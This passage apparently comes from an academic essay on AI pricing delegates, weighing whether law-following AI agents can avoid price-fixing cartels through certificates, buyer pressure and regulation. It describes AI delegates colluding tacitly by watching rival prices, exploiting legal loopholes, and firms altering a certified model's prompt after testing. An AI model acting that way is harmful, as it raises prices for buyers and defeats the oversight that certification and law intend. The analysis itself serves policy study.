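Each seller does better with a certificate, whatever the other does, so both get one and earn 600. The sellers are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and the buyers again benefit because the sellers fail to cooperate. Two constrained maximizers would agree to do without certificates. A seller gains by leaving the cartel only if more than two thirds of buyers prefer certified sellers, because only then does A earn more than 800 by being the first to get a certificate.

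A certificate is worth most to buyers who must commit before they know the price. The buyer who values a unit at 80 and must spend 30 adapting her machinery will do so if she expects to pay 40, but not 60. If A can convince her that the price will stay at 40, it gains a sale worth 20. Ten such customers would make up for the 200 that A gives up by refusing to collude, as long as they did not buy from B instead.

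Large buyers could insist on certificates. *Law-Following AI* suggests that government agents might refuse to deal with AI agents that are not verifiably law-following. If the government makes more than a quarter of all purchases and refuses to buy from either cartel member, each seller's profit from the pact falls below 600. That threat would be less credible for a product the government cannot do without.

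All of this depends on the certificate describing the delegate that actually sets the price, and a firm can change its model's prompt after a tester has examined the model. B could also win customers back by charging slightly less than A, which would shrink the reward for being certified. And if certificates became common, sellers looking for cartel partners would know to approach those without one.

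A rule requiring every seller to use a law-following delegate would remove the disadvantage of being the only one to refuse to collude. An owner who would never choose such a delegate for her own firm could vote for a rule that imposed one on every firm, like the owners in the ten trades, who all gain from a general ban on price-fixing.

Many firms rent their models from a few developers, so a government might bind most sellers by regulating those developers. But a voluntary agreement among developers would face the same difficulty as one among the trades. If law-following agents are less useful to their principals, a developer that sells agents willing to break the law will attract customers from the others.

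Of these reasons, winning the buyers' business most clearly fits a morality of mutual advantage, since A gives up the pact and the buyers reward it by buying from it. A rule for all sellers also fits, for people who save more as buyers than they lose as owners. A penalty works only through A's self-interest. It gives A a reason to respect the buyers but no share in a benefit that both sides produce. A universal agreement might still justify the law that imposes the penalty.

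None of these reasons applies if the pact would stay hidden, the buyers cannot tell one delegate from another, and the other trades would not respond. A law-following delegate would refuse even then. Gauthier's defense of constrained maximization does not justify this refusal, because it relies on other people recognizing the disposition. A principal who still chooses the law-following delegate does so out of concern for the buyers or respect for the law. *Law-Following AI* appeals to respect for the law, arguing that democratically enacted law has more legitimacy than values chosen by a developer. This may be a good reason, but it relies on a duty from outside the theory of mutual advantage.

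### Law-abiding delegates and lawful collusion

Even a law-abiding delegate could charge 60. It would refuse B's invitation to fix the price, watch what B charged, and keep its price at 60 for as long as B did. If both sellers are patient enough, A still earns 800. Obeying the law therefore costs A 200 only if the sellers need an agreement to keep the price up. If they can do that by watching each other's prices, A's refusal to collude doesn't reduce its profit or help the buyers.

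*Law-Following AI* lists a more general version of this problem among its open questions. Law-following agents will have strong incentives to find legal ways of reaching their goals, including ways legislators would have forbidden if they had thought of them. But legislators have had decades to think about tacit collusion, so lack of awareness is not the main obstacle to closing that loophole.

A firm could ask more of its AI delegate than the law does. It could tell the delegate to avoid collusion, as Keppo and colleagues did, though it would want wording that left it with a competitive profit. It could also tell the delegate to set each price as if its rival would never react. Turner doubted that a court could order this, but a firm easily can. The myopic DeepSeek sellers in the pricing experiments had much the same instruction, and they charged the competitive price. The instruction would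 have to cover only pricing, since a delegate that ignored the future altogether might also neglect repairs or cheat regular customers.

This broader restraint costs A 200 a day and doesn't save it from a fine, because the conduct it gives up is legal. Only business from buyers or a new rule could make the restraint worthwhile. A certificate would have to cover both the messages a delegate sends and how it responds to its rival's prices. Tran and Yu's test of forced price cuts could help check those responses.

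New legislation would have more effect on law-following delegates than on henchmen. If a legislature adopted Harrington's proposal to ban strategies that punish price cuts, a henchman would weigh the new penalty against its chance of being caught, while a law-following delegate would have to stop punishing price cuts even if nobody was watching. But the delegate would have the same difficulty as a regulator in telling punishment from ordinary competition.

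A law-following delegate would also be free to collude where the law exempts collusion. An American firm's delegate could help fix export prices through a registered Webb-Pomerene association, as long as the importing country's law did not forbid it. Foreign buyers would then pay 60 even though the delegate had done everything its designers asked.
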